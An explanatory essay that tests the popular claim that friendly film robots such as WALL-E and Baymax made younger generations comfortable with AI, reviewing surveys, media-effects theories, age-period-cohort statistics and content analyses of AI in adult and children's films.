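# AI companions in fiction and young people's comfort with AI

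## The claim that friendly screen robots made the young comfortable with AI

Robots and thinking computers have appeared in films since the 1920s, and for a long time many of the best-known ones were dangerous. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of its crew. The machine in *The Terminator* (1984) is an assassin in human skin. Children's films later made friendly robots famous, including WALL-E, the lonely rubbish-compacting robot of Pixar's 2008 film, and Baymax, the inflatable nurse of Disney's *Big Hero 6* (2014). People now hold long conversations with AI chatbots, and some treat them as friends or partners. A popular idea is that people who grew up with WALL-E and Baymax are more at ease with AI than those who grew up with HAL and the Terminator, and that the films are the reason.

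That idea is really a chain of four claims:

1. Portrayals of robots and AI became friendlier.
2. Younger people saw the friendly portrayals, while older people mostly saw the hostile ones.
3. Seeing them changed how viewers felt about real AI.
4. This change explains why younger people are more comfortable with AI today.

In *Intergenerational differences on the cultural imagery of AI*, Freire-Sánchez, López-González and Rodríguez López-Ros start from a 2023 survey in which Baby Boomers and Generation X saw AI differently from Millennials and Generation Z. They propose that animated films full of robot friends and heroes helped to widen this gap. They analysed films but tested no viewers, so their evidence concerns how the portrayals changed and leaves open whether the films affected viewers' attitudes to AI.

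The last claim in the list also depends on younger people actually being more comfortable with AI, which needs separate evidence. Even if every claim is true, the films may explain very little of the difference between age groups. Their contribution is the effect on a viewer multiplied by the difference in viewing, which may be small because many people in their forties have watched films like *WALL-E* with their children. Suppose, using invented numbers, that friendly robots add 5 points to a viewer's comfort on a 100-point scale, and that 90% of teenagers and 60% of people in their forties have seen them. The films then account for 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points of the difference between the two groups. If the whole difference is 15 points, other causes must account for nine tenths of it.

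Surveys usually report age differences by generation, so it helps to list each generation's birth years beside the films. The years for the Silent Generation come from Pew Research Center's *The Whys and Hows of Generations Research* (2015), and those for the Boomers through the Millennials come from Dimock's *Defining generations* (2019). Pew's range for Generation Z is given in The Week's *Inside the contested birth years of generations*. The range for Generation Alpha comes from *Welcome Gen Beta* by McCrindle, the research firm that coined the name Generation Alpha.

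| Generation | Born | Age in 2026 | Age when *WALL-E* came out (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1928–1945 | 81–98 | 63–80 |
| Baby Boomers | 1946–1964 | 62–80 | 44–62 |
| Generation X | 1965–1980 | 46–61 | 28–43 |
| Millennials | 1981–1996 | 30–45 | 12–27 |
| Generation Z | 1997–2012 | 14–29 | 11 or younger, or not yet born |
| Generation Alpha | 2010–2024 | 2–16 | not yet born |

Someone born in 2010 belongs to Generation Z by one scheme and to Generation Alpha by the other. Dimock calls the cutoffs tools and expects the data to show gradual change more than a sharp break. The survey behind the Spanish paper groups Millennials with the young, yet the oldest of them were 27 when *WALL-E* reached cinemas and 33 when Baymax did. If Millennials are as comfortable with AI as Generation Z, those two films are unlikely to be the reason.

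### Companions, comfort and trust

An AI companion here means an AI system that someone uses for conversation, friendship, emotional support or romance, whether or not its makers built it for that. Surveys define the term differently, so they can report different rates of use even when people's behaviour is the same. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, asked American teenagers about "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) contrasts these with assistants and homework tools. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, counts anyone who uses a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude for social, emotional or personal purposes. By that broader definition, 27% of American adults who use the internet are users of AI companions.

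A social robot is a physical machine designed to interact with people in human-like ways. Baymax would be one if he existed. Most AI companions are text on a phone or a voice from a speaker, which makes them much more like HAL, a calm voice and a camera lens, than like Baymax. So the popular claim also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that warm feelings about a robot with a body carry over to software without one.

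Comfort means feeling no unease at using a system or being near it. It depends heavily on the task, and a favourable view of robots in general does not guarantee it. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed European Union surveys of 80,396 people from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Interviewers asked people for their general view of robots and how they would feel about particular uses, on a scale from "totally uncomfortable" to "totally comfortable". In 2017 the average general view was 5.8 out of 9, but the average comfort score for robots that provide services and companionship to elderly and infirm people was 3.3 out of 9.

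Acceptance is the willingness to use AI companions or to approve of others using them. Trust is the belief either that the system is reliable and truthful or that it means well. A 16-year-old might chat with an AI character every night about her day, feel no unease, and happily recommend it to a friend. She might also never take its word on how many painkillers are safe, and assume the company designed it to keep her talking. She is comfortable with the system and accepts it, but trusts it in neither sense. Conversely, a patient may believe that a surgical robot is more precise than any human hand and still dread the operation. Figures on how many teenagers use AI companions are therefore poor evidence of whether they trust them.

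### How a film could change a viewer

Researchers have proposed several ways in which fictional robots might shape feelings about real machines. These proposals make different predictions, and one counts against the popular claim, though they are often mentioned together as if they supported one another.

Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to repeated media portrayals shifts what people believe about the real world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in 1976 for television, whose stories reached nearly everyone and repeated the same patterns every night. Applied to robots, the theory predicts that viewers will become more comfortable with them if most of the robots they see on screen are helpers, and more afraid if most are killers. The effect should be larger in heavy viewers and strongest where people have no experience of real robots. Later researchers applied the theory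 to separate genres, reasoning that someone who watches mostly science fiction gets a different picture of technology from someone who watches mostly local news.

Cultivation fits the popular claim well, except that the basic theory applies to adults too. A 46-year-old who watches today's friendlier films should drift towards friendlier attitudes, and the generations should then converge. To explain a lasting gap, one has to add that early impressions stick. Political scientists make a similar assumption about party loyalty. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (Gelman, 2009) describes a version in which voters settle on a party somewhere between 15 and 25. If comfort with AI sets at the same ages, the films that mattered for people born in 1980 came out between 1995 and 2005. *The Terminator* came out when they were four, too early to matter, and the same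 is true of *Big Hero 6* for people born in 2010. The popular claim therefore needs evidence that these attitudes set much earlier, in early childhood.

Mere exposure is a simpler idea, made famous by the psychologist Robert Zajonc. It holds that people come to like things they meet often, whether or not they learn anything good about them. On this account, even a villain like the Terminator makes robots familiar, just as WALL-E does, and comfort should depend on how many fictional robots a person has seen. Older people have had more decades to see them, so mere exposure could be real and still give no reason to expect the young to be more comfortable with AI.

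Narrative transportation is the state of being absorbed in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who developed the idea in 2000, argued that absorbed readers and viewers raise fewer objections, so they are less resistant to the beliefs built into the story. If so, one film that a child loved and watched thirty times may influence the child more than a dozen half-watched ones, and the same film may affect two people to quite different degrees. An absorbing film about a murderous computer should also frighten viewers more than a dull one. To test the idea, a researcher has to measure absorption, rather than just count films, and check whether the most absorbed viewers are also the ones whose attitudes changed.

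The explanation based on mental models predicts the narrowest effect. A mental model is the set of linked ideas a person uses to understand what something is and how it will behave. A child who has watched Baymax may link "large, white and soft" with "gentle" and "looks after people". These links come to mind only when the child meets something that matches part of the pattern, such as a padded white robot in a hospital corridor. The effect of a film should therefore appear when a real robot resembles the fictional one, and weaken as the resemblance decreases. A text box on a phone has almost nothing in common with Baymax. If this is the main mechanism, friendly films may make young people more comfortable with social robots in care homes but do little to make them comfortable with chatbots.

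Appearance complicates all of these accounts. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, but find them eerie when they look almost human. The warmth returns only when the likeness is complete. WALL-E, a box with binocular eyes, and Baymax, a balloon, are far from looking almost human, while the Terminator has living skin over a metal skeleton. The first two are also kind and the Terminator is cruel, so comparing reactions to these characters cannot show whether people are responding to the robots' behavior or their appearance.

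### Other reasons the young might be more at ease

If a survey does find that younger people are more comfortable with AI, several possible explanations have nothing to do with films. The most obvious is direct experience. Dimock points out that the oldest members of Generation Z were 10 when the iPhone went on sale, and that they largely take constant connection for granted, whereas Millennials had to adapt to it. Today's children also use AI itself, including 86% of Americans aged 9 to 17 (Common Sense Media, 2026). If stories matter most to people with no experience of the real thing, according to cultivation theory, then stories should influence these children less and less.

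However, experience with a technology does not always make people more comfortable with it. Gnambs and Appel describe two opposing expectations. One is that unease about a strange technology fades with familiarity. The other is that people are drawn to a technology while it is remote, but start to avoid it as it gets closer and its drawbacks seem larger. Europeans became more wary of robots between 2012 and 2017, especially robots at work, which fits the second expectation better. According to Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), young Americans have become less optimistic about AI even as their exposure to it has grown.

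Life stage could also explain young people's comfort with AI. Teenagers experiment with identities and relationships, have free evenings, and do not yet have jobs that AI could threaten. All of this was true long before Pixar existed. Space Daily's *A survey across 142 countries found that about almost a quarter* (2026) summarises a Meta-Gallup survey in which people aged 19 to 29 were the loneliest group. Loneliness could plausibly push people towards AI companions, in which case comfort with AI would peak among people in their twenties. If childhood films were the cause, the divide would instead fall between people born before and after a certain date.

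The last rival explanation is that younger people are more open to new technology in general. If so, the age gap in comfort with AI companions should be similar to the gap for inventions that have no friendly screen counterpart like Baymax. The European surveys allow a rough comparison. In 2017 the correlation between age and comfort was −0.18 for robots that help and keep company with elderly people, and −0.20 for driverless cars. (A correlation of −1 would mean that comfort falls in perfect step with age, and 0 that the two are unrelated.) Both correlations are weak, and they are nearly the same. If young people were especially fond of robot companions, the first should have been clearly stronger.

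Part of such a gap may come from differences in education. Younger Europeans in these surveys had spent more years in education, and people with more education viewed robots more favourably whatever their age. Once Gnambs and Appel took education, gender and employment into account, a ten-year difference in age went with a difference of less than one percent in people's general view of robots. These surveys predate modern chatbots, so they cannot settle whether the same is true of AI companions now, but they show that a simple comparison of young and old can easily pick up other differences between the groups.

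### Age, period and cohort

There is a deeper difficulty, and more careful questions in a single survey cannot remove it. Take two people who answer the same survey in 2026, one aged 16 and one aged 46. Their birth years are 2010 and 1980. Suppose the 16-year-old scores 60 on a 100-point scale of comfort with AI and the 46-year-old scores 45. (The scores are again invented, and stand for the averages of their age groups.) Three sorts of cause could be at work:

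- An age effect comes from being at a certain stage of life. If this is the cause, 16-year-olds score 60 in any decade, and this one will have cooled to 45 by the age of 46.
- A cohort effect comes from being born at a certain time, and keeps with the group as it ages. Childhood films belong here, if they work as the popular claim supposes.
- A period effect changes everyone at a given time. The arrival of chatbots is an example.

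In a single survey, birth year equals survey year minus age, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. If each added year of age brings *a* points of comfort and each later year of birth brings *c* points, then the 16-year-old, who is 30 years younger and was born 30 years later, should be 30*c* − 30*a* points more comfortable. The gap is 15 points, so *c* − *a* = 0.5, which is one equation with two unknowns. Birth year could explain the whole gap (*c* = 0.5, *a* = 0), or age could (*c* = 0, *a* = −0.5). People could even warm to AI as they grow older (*a* = 0.5) while each new birth year starts out a full point warmer than the last (*c* = 1). A larger sample does not help, because the equation stays the same.

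When a younger and an older person answer the same survey, anything that raised or lowered everyone's comfort with AI equally can't explain the gap between them. Present circumstances can still produce a gap if they affect the two people differently. For example, the younger person might use a chatbot every day for help with chemistry homework, while the older one might know AI mainly through rumours about redundancies. In a single survey, the resulting gap looks the same as one caused by youth or birth year.

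Pew Research Center now does generational analysis only when it can compare today's young adults with young adults at an earlier date, because comparing today's young with today's old cannot show a difference between generations. In its marijuana data, for example, support for legalisation among Baby Boomers fell from 47% in 1978 to 17% in 1990. In 1990 the oldest members of Generation X were only in their early to mid-twenties, yet just 21% of that generation were in favour, compared with 43% of Boomers at a similar age in 1973. As Pew argues, this points to a period effect, the mood of the 1980s, rather than to people outgrowing the view. By 2015, when the Boomers were 25 years older, half of them supported legalisation again.

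Quick changes in attitude are especially informative because people's birth years stay the same and they age little in a year or two. The share of Generation Z who say that AI makes them excited fell from 36% to 22% in one year, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). What they watched as children did not change during that year, so it did not cause the drop.

Repeated surveys still do not solve the problem completely. Carry the invented example forward to 2036 and compare three accounts of it:

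| Age in 2036 | Born | Age effect only | Cohort effect only | Cohort effect, plus everyone losing half a point a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2020 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| 26 | 2010 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| 46 | 1990 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 56 | 1980 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

The first two accounts give different scores, so a survey in 2036 could distinguish between them. The first and last give the same scores in every row. Surveys in 2036 and later would produce identical data whether people cool towards AI as they age, or childhood has a permanent effect while the public as a whole cools towards AI.

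Statisticians call this the identification problem. Gelman illustrates it with a hypothetical example about American party loyalty, in which the whole country moves towards the Democrats by 1% a year, each person moves towards the Republicans by 1% with each year of age, and each year's newborns are 1% more Republican than the last. The three trends cancel exactly, so they don't show up in any data. Separating them requires outside assumptions. Gelman thinks some are more sensible than others, because it is odd to suppose that every new cohort precisely undoes a national trend. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) notes that there are infinitely many solutions until the analyst adds a constraint, such as treating the two youngest age groups as alike, and that the constraint changes the estimates.

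The data can still reveal a bend in the trend without such help. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that only the straight-line parts of the age, period and cohort effects are impossible to tell apart, and that departures from a straight line can be separated. The film explanation therefore implies a definite prediction. If friendly robots left a lasting mark on children, comfort should rise more sharply from one birth year to the next among people young enough to have grown up with them than among other people, and that sharper rise should stay with the same people as they age.

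Finding a jump in comfort with AI between birth years would take decades of comparable surveys. Today's kind of conversational AI did not exist in 1996, so there is no record of how people born in 1980 felt about it at 16. Even a jump at the right birth years would not show what caused it. The iPhone went on sale in 2007 and *WALL-E* came out in 2008, so nearly every child who grew up with one grew up with the other. To separate the film's effect from the phone's, researchers have to compare people of the same age who saw different stories, or show people the stories in an experiment.

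## AI in films for general audiences since the 1920s

The first claim in the chain, that robots and AI on screen became friendlier, is the easiest to check because most of the films survive and anyone can count them. Comparing WALL-E and Baymax with HAL and the Terminator proves little, since someone could pick four other characters to show the opposite trend. The claim holds only if friendly machines were scarce in the films that older people grew up with, or if hostile ones have become scarce since.

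The best-known films about AI include both dangerous and friendly machines, often released within a few years of each other. In *Metropolis* (1927), a robot disguised as a woman incites workers to a riot that floods their own homes. Robby the Robot, who cannot harm a person, first appeared in *Forbidden Planet* (1956) and returned in *The Invisible Boy* (1957) to defeat an evil supercomputer. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills members of its ship's crew. *Star Wars* introduced the loyal robots R2-D2 and C-3PO in 1977, and in *Demon Seed*, released the same year, a computer imprisons and impregnates a woman. The killer robot of *The Terminator* (1984) was followed by a military robot that becomes gentle and runs away after a lightning strike in *Short Circuit* (1986), and by a Terminator that protects a boy in *Terminator 2* (1991). In 1999, cinemas showed both *The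 Matrix*, in which machines farm people for energy, and *The Iron Giant*, in which a robot built as a weapon chooses not to act as one. *Her* (2013) is a love story between a man and an operating system. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot escapes and leaves the man who helped her to die in a locked room.

A member of Generation X born in 1970 was 7 when *Star Wars* came out. The popular claim depends on films having a lasting influence in early childhood, and Generation X also had famous friendly robots at that age.

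Murphy studied more than 50 films about human-level AI for the book *AI in the Movies*. Writing in The Conversation (2024), Murphy finds that the fear of AI has stayed remarkably constant while its setting has changed, from the Cold War in the 1950s to the space race, then video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Murphy also thinks that filmmakers in recent decades have questioned this fear more and produced more positive portrayals of AI, such as WALL-E. These observations could both be true, but measuring any shift in the balance between fearful and positive portrayals requires a content analysis, in which researchers sort a set of films into fixed categories and count the results.

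### Counting friendly and hostile machines

In *Untold AI*, Chris Noessel (2018), a designer who writes about the interfaces in science fiction, scored about 120 films and television series on how they portray AI. He began with titles that people at a workshop in Norway could remember and filled the gaps from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. Scores ranged from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive). The first *Terminator* film is very negative. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* gets +2 for the android Data, and the *Transformers* films get 0 because their good robots balance their bad ones. The yearly average starts very low with *Metropolis*, climbs slowly for 90 years, and ends just below zero in 2017.

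This is weak support for the popular claim because the early part of the line contains so few films. Only two date from before 1950, *Metropolis* and another German film, *Der Herr der Welt*, and they set the low starting point. Noessel's summary puts the high point of positive AI in the 1960s, but in his text he credits three films of the 1950s (*The Day the Earth Stood Still*, *Forbidden Planet* and *The Invisible Boy*) and describes the years from 1960 to 1980 as neutral to bad. This is probably because he also charts a running average of everything released up to each year, which three films with friendly robots could raise sharply. If the two German films scored −2 each and the three American ones +2 each, the running average would have risen from −2 to +0.4. Measured from the 1950s instead of the 1920s, the tone of screen AI fell and then partly recovered.

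Noessel also compared two imagined viewers, one who has watched everything since *Metropolis* and one who has watched only the last 35 years of releases. For about three decades after 1973, the second viewer had the friendlier picture of AI, because *Metropolis* had dropped out of the 35-year window. In 2003, two *Matrix* sequels and a third *Terminator* film made the second viewer's picture the darker one. By 2017 the two pictures were nearly identical. Because 35 years is much longer than a Generation Z childhood, the comparison can't establish what today's teenagers watched, but it gives no sign that newer audiences received a friendlier set of films.

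Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a far larger count, found that the AI was villainous about half the time and that this proportion stayed the same for seventy years. For the count, Daniel Parris trained a model to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries, pick out the films with an AI character, and class that character as friend or foe. Parris doesn't report how often the model was right. A model that guessed at random would also class about half the characters as foes in every decade, and one that guessed some of the time would make any real trend look weaker.

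In Parris's data, AI became more common in films in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and it now appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films. If the share had once been 5%, a hypothetical figure, with half the AIs villainous then as now, someone who sees 40 films a year would have gone from seeing one friendly and one hostile AI a year to seeing three of each. If mere exposure makes people comfortable, that viewer should now be more at ease with AI. Cultivation predicts no such change, because the balance between friendly and hostile AIs is the same.

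In two smaller studies, friendly portrayals slightly outnumbered hostile ones. Oliveira and Yadollahi (2024), in *Robots in movies*, analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots. They found polarised portrayals, in which robots were either extraordinarily socially skilled or violent and destructive, with the sociable kind slightly more common. The focus on social robots helps explain this result, because it excludes hostile AIs such as HAL, a ship's computer, and Skynet, the military network that sends the Terminators.

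The other study, Hammele's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, is a German thesis that later became a book. It sorts 71 Western feature films made between 1970 and 2020 by their central plot. According to Kurpicz-Briki's *Threat, liberation and relationship*, the AI threatens a person or a whole society in 29 of the films (about two in five). In 21 (nearly a third), the AI is the good side and has to free itself from people who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it. Another 20 are about a romance, a friendship or a bond between parent and child.

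In this scheme every film of the 1970s is a threat story, and the liberation and relationship plots begin only in the 1980s. This change came too early to divide the generations as the popular claim requires, because the children of that time were the younger half of Generation X and the oldest Millennials. The 1970s also look darker than they were, because Hammele included only films set in a recognisable future on Earth, which excludes *Star Wars*. From 2010 the plots become more mixed and complex, so giving each film a single label is harder to defend.

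According to Kurpicz-Briki, dangerous AI in films from the 1970s to the 1990s relied mostly on physical strength or on being hard to destroy, while in the 2010s it relied on cunning, manipulation and connections to other machines. Someone who learned about AI from the later films would have more reason to distrust a persuasive voice on a phone than to fear a robot in the street.

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) analyses IMDb synopses of 113 films, 565 pages in all. Software cut the synopses into short passages and grouped the passages by shared vocabulary. It could place 73% of the text, and of that text, 27% fell into a group the paper calls "antagonist" and 22% into one it calls "support". Hostility again seems to be ahead, but these percentages are shares of text rather than of films, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than a film with a short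 one.

The group names also fit loosely, because the software can separate gunfights from space battles but can't identify whose side an AI is on. Typical words in the support group are "ship", "rebel", "imperial" and "falcon", which come from *Star Wars*, while those in the antagonist group include "door", "gun" and "truck". In one of the antagonist group's sample passages, from *Terminator 2*, the reprogrammed Terminator pushes the boy to safety and shoots at his pursuer. HAL appears in a third group, called "institution", in a passage where he wishes an astronaut a happy birthday and beats him at chess.

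Portrayals of AI in film may have become darker since 2020. IMDb tags 186 feature films released between 2014 and 2024 with "artificial intelligence". From 2014 to 2019, the most popular of these each year, measured by traffic on the site, had helpful AI in five of the six years. Examples include the robots that assist the astronauts in *Interstellar* and the talking suit in *Spider-Man: Homecoming*. The exception is *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. From 2020 to 2024, only two of the five most popular films had helpful AI. The others include *Superintelligence*, in which an AI considers whether to destroy humanity, and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, whose villain is a program called the Entity.

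Eleven films are too few to establish a shift. If the seven friendly ones were spread at random across the eleven years, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least five falling in the first six years. Two of the eleven also hardly concern AI. The hologram assistant in *Spider-Man: Into the Spider-Verse* appears in a scene after the credits, and *Don't Look Up* is about a comet, with algorithms in the background.

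Science fiction as a whole has grown gloomier since the 1950s. For The Pudding's *Who killed the world?* (2024), a journalist used ChatGPT-4o to code the 200 science fiction films and shows with the most IMDb votes in each of those decades. The typical 1950s story took place in the audience's own time, and its heroes used science to defeat a mysterious threat. Later stories were increasingly set in dystopian futures, with more inequality and suffering. The journalist checked samples of the model's answers against plot synopses but gives no error rate. The sample also includes stories without AI, and some of the bleak futures included friendly robots, so the result shows only that viewers born later saw bleaker futures.

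### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how to score a film that has both good and bad AI. *Terminator 2* and *WALL-E* each have a robot hero and a machine villain. The villain in *WALL-E* is the spaceship's autopilot, which has a glowing red eye like HAL's. The table applies four possible scoring rules to these two films and to *2001*.

| Rule | *2001* (1968) | *Terminator 2* (1991) | *WALL-E* (2008) |
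|---|---|---|---|
| Does any AI threaten people? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the main AI character a friend? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What is the balance of the whole story? | Bad | Mixed | Mostly good |
| Is the future worse than the present? | No | Yes | Yes |

Between 1968 and 2008, films did not change by the first rule, became friendlier by the second, and became more dystopian by the third. None of these answers is wrong, and which one matters depends on how films affect people. The second rule is right if children become attached to the hero, but the first or third is better if they absorb a general sense of what machines are likely to do.

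Noessel scored whole stories because he thought their lessons came from the plot, not from any one character. The lesson of a film with only evil AIs is to stay away from AI, while the lesson of a film with both good and evil AIs is to avoid whatever made the evil one evil. Scoring whole stories is sensible, but a single number hides the difference between a film with two strong opposing AIs and a film that is neutral about AI. He also departed from the rule when it was awkward. Data has an evil twin, Lore, but the series still gets +2. Another rater might have given it +1, and with only one rater there is no way to tell how much such choices affect the scores.

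Long film series also skew lists of AI films. Six *Terminator* films and ten *Star Wars* films make up 14% of the 113 titles that Peiro and colleagues used, which is why those two series dominate the largest groups. Noessel's list has five *Terminator* films, and he admits that the series carries too much weight. Counting each series once would give a single little-seen robot film as much weight as forty years of *Star Wars*.

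The starting list matters too, because titles that people remember at a workshop tend to be famous, and famous AIs may be more hostile than ordinary ones. Spiegel observes in *Mensch und Maschine* that discussions of the dangers of AI almost always echo Skynet or HAL. Noessel also left out comedies because he found it hard to separate the joke from the fictional world, which probably removed some harmless robots. IMDb tags depend on who did the tagging, and Wikipedia summaries are more likely to mention an AI that drives the plot than one with a minor role.

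These counts all cover what studios released, but children do not see every film. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* both had R ratings in the United States, which are meant to keep unaccompanied children out. Portrayals of AI in the films ten-year-olds watched could therefore have become much friendlier while the average for all films stayed the same. Finding out requires looking at children's films separately.

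### Films about AI companions

Classifying AIs as friend or foe works worst for the films most relevant to AI companions, because in many of them the AI is dangerous without being hostile. Cave and Dihal (2019) provide a better scheme in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 fiction and non-fiction works and arranged what they found into four hopes, each with a parallel fear. Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on who is in control.

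| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

HAL and the Terminator belong in the last row, and companions in the row above, where the danger requires no malfunction or ill will. A companion can cause alienation by doing its job so well that its owner stops needing anyone else.

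*Her* is the best-known example. Theodore, who writes other people's love letters for a living, is lonely after his marriage ends and falls in love with Samantha, the voice of his new operating system. She is funny, curious and fond of him, and she never threatens anybody. He is hurt when he learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, she and the other operating systems leave. A model that sorts characters into friends and foes would have to classify Samantha as a friend, though few viewers would take the film as a recommendation of AI companions.

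The Journal reports that the writer George Zarkadakis sees predictions of rebellious machines as expressing a fear that our partners and children might abandon us, however well we treat them. Applied to films, this reading suits *Her*, and perhaps *Blade Runner*, in which one of the replicants returns to confront his maker. It is less convincing for HAL, who has no wish to leave and kills the crew partly because they plan to disconnect him.

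The German film *I'm Your Man* (2021) treats AI companions almost as a policy question. Alma, a scientist, has to live with Tom, a robot built to be her ideal partner, and write an expert opinion on whether people should be allowed to marry such machines. She grows attached to him but still advises against it, because she thinks people whose every wish is met would become dependent and lose the will to deal with anyone real. *Computerliebe. KI-Partner\*innen im Film* (Beaufaÿs, 2024) uses this film and *Her* to examine power between men and women, since a partner made to order may preserve the usual roles or undermine them.

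Horror films have combined the fear that machines will turn on people with the fear that people will become too attached to them. In *M3GAN* (2022), a toy designer builds a lifelike doll for her orphaned niece and tells it to protect the girl from harm. The doll takes the instruction literally. It kills a neighbour's dog, then the neighbour, and eventually turns on the designer, as machines do in many earlier films. Before that, the film spends a long time on the girl's attachment to the doll. Her aunt is busy and awkward with children, while the doll is always available. The girl comes to prefer the doll to her aunt and lashes out when adults take it away, and the toy company is eager to sell more of them.

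In *Companion* (2025), the danger comes instead from the owner. Iris believes she is an ordinary woman on a weekend away with her boyfriend, Josh, but she is a rented robot whose intelligence he sets with a slider on his phone. He has altered her software so that she can kill, and he uses her to get rid of a rich man whose money he wants. The audience spends most of the film hoping she escapes. In Hammele's terms this is a liberation story, and its warning is about what people might do with a partner who cannot refuse.

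Films about AI companions, such as *Her*, could affect viewers differently from stories of revolt. At the end of *The Terminator*, the heroine crushes the machine in a hydraulic press, ending the immediate danger. Samantha, the AI in *Her*, does nothing that would call for her defeat. After two hours in her pleasant company, a viewer might be more comfortable with the idea of talking to software but less inclined to trust its affection. A study that measures only whether people feel warmly about AI would miss this reduced trust.

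Relationships with AI seldom last on screen. Kurpicz-Briki reports that 16 of Hammele's 20 relationship films are about romance or the bond between parent and child, and that all of these relationships eventually fail. The other four are about friendship, and in them the human usually rejects the AI at first and accepts it after they carry out a mission together. Baymax fits this pattern, as a friend who helps a boy and his human friends defeat a villain. Most people who use AI companions have no such mission, and their conversations are much closer to Theodore's.

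Younger people also saw unfriendly AI in films. *Her* and *Companion* were rated R in the United States, but *M3GAN* was rated PG-13, which lets teenagers in. An American born in 2009 could have seen *Big Hero 6* at the age of 5 and *M3GAN* at 13.

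## Robots and AI in children's films and books

If friendly robots had a lasting effect on people born since the late 1990s, it was probably through children's films, television and books. The most directly relevant study is the Spanish paper by Freire-Sánchez and colleagues on animated films.

### Twenty animated films

One study examined 20 animated films with AI characters and an intended audience aged 6 to 18. These were the films of this kind with the highest IMDb ratings in July 2023, ranging from *WALL-E*, with 8.4 out of 10, to *Ratchet & Clank*, with 5.5. The study checked each film for 15 features that earlier scholars had found in science fiction. These include whether machines rebel, whether the future is dystopian, whether the AI becomes conscious, whether the attempt to build a perfect artificial being leads to tragedy, and whether the robot obeys Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics,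 which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority.

They concluded that intelligent robots in children's films are friends, mentors or heroes. The main character is typically a child, and the robot helps them with parents, schoolmates or the troubles of growing up. Rounded robots without human features, such as Baymax and EVE from *WALL-E*, tend to be carers or helpers. Robots with more human expressions and bodies, such as Astro Boy, tend to be looking for an identity and a place in the world.

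The paper gives some totals in its text and lists each film's features. The table below compares the totals with the list, then splits the films into the ten oldest and the ten newest.

| Feature | Total in the text | Total from the list of films | 1999–2010 (10 films) | 2012–2022 (10 films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human main character | 11 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Dystopian future | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Machines rebel | 9 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
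| Robot obeys Asimov's laws | "most" | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| AI becomes conscious | not given | 11 | 4 | 7 |

Freire-Sánchez and colleagues report nine machine rebellions in their text but list seven, and they say "most" robots obey Asimov's laws when half do. They play down the rebellions as mainly philosophical, with robots departing from the established order or becoming conscious rather than fighting people. That description fits Ralph, a video game villain who leaves his own game to win a medal, but not *9*, in which machines have wiped out humanity, or *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, in which robots round up everyone on Earth.

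None of the 15 features covers whether the robot is a friend. The closest is a human main character with a robot as "antagonist or secondary character", which applies to both Baymax and the Omnidroid, the robot in *The Incredibles* that learns to kill superheroes. The main conclusion about friends, mentors and heroes is therefore based on the researchers' general impression of the films, not on these counts.

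That impression contains some mistakes. They name Deborahbot 5000 as a villain of *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, but it is one of two faulty robots that help the family, and the villain is a phone assistant called PAL. They list *Meet the Robinsons* among the films with faithful companions, but the only AI character they coded in it is Doris, a robotic bowler hat that enslaves humanity in one version of the future. They also call two other robots villains, although they marked both as obeying Asimov's laws.

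Several of the characters the paper counts as AI aren't AI. Joy in *Inside Out* is an emotion in a girl's head, Jimmy Neutron is a human boy, and Minion in *Megamind* is a talking fish in a robot suit. The researchers included Ralph because they regarded video game characters as part of the arcade machine's AI. Without *Inside Out*, *Jimmy Neutron*, *Megamind* and the two Ralph films, 15 films remain. Machines rebel in five of them according to the paper's coding, about the same share as in the full set.

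The conclusion probably still holds, because at least 12 of those 15 films have a sympathetic robot, though often alongside a dangerous machine.

The popular claim, however, is about change over time, and ten older and ten newer films are too few to be much help in testing it. By the paper's coding, rebellions rose from two in the older films to five in the newer ones, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But the result depends on which characters are counted. The researchers coded WALL-E and EVE but not the ship's autopilot, which locks up its captain. Counting every film in which any machine turns on its makers or users gives four older films (*The Incredibles*, *Meet the Robinsons*, *WALL-E* and *9*), or five with *Astro Boy*, and two newer ones (*Next Gen* and *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*), which reverses the trend.

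A more serious problem is that Freire-Sánchez and colleagues compared films for two audiences, children and adults, rather than films from two periods. They did not code any adult films, and took their picture of them from earlier scholarship, which dwells on *The Terminator*, *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*. Their own examples of dark films for adults include *I, Robot* (2004) and *Automata* (2014), which came out while Generation Z was growing up. Children's films are gentler than adult films about most things, and were in 1970 too. Showing that the young had friendlier robots than their parents did would require comparing their children's stories with earlier ones, but the oldest film in the sample dates from 1999.

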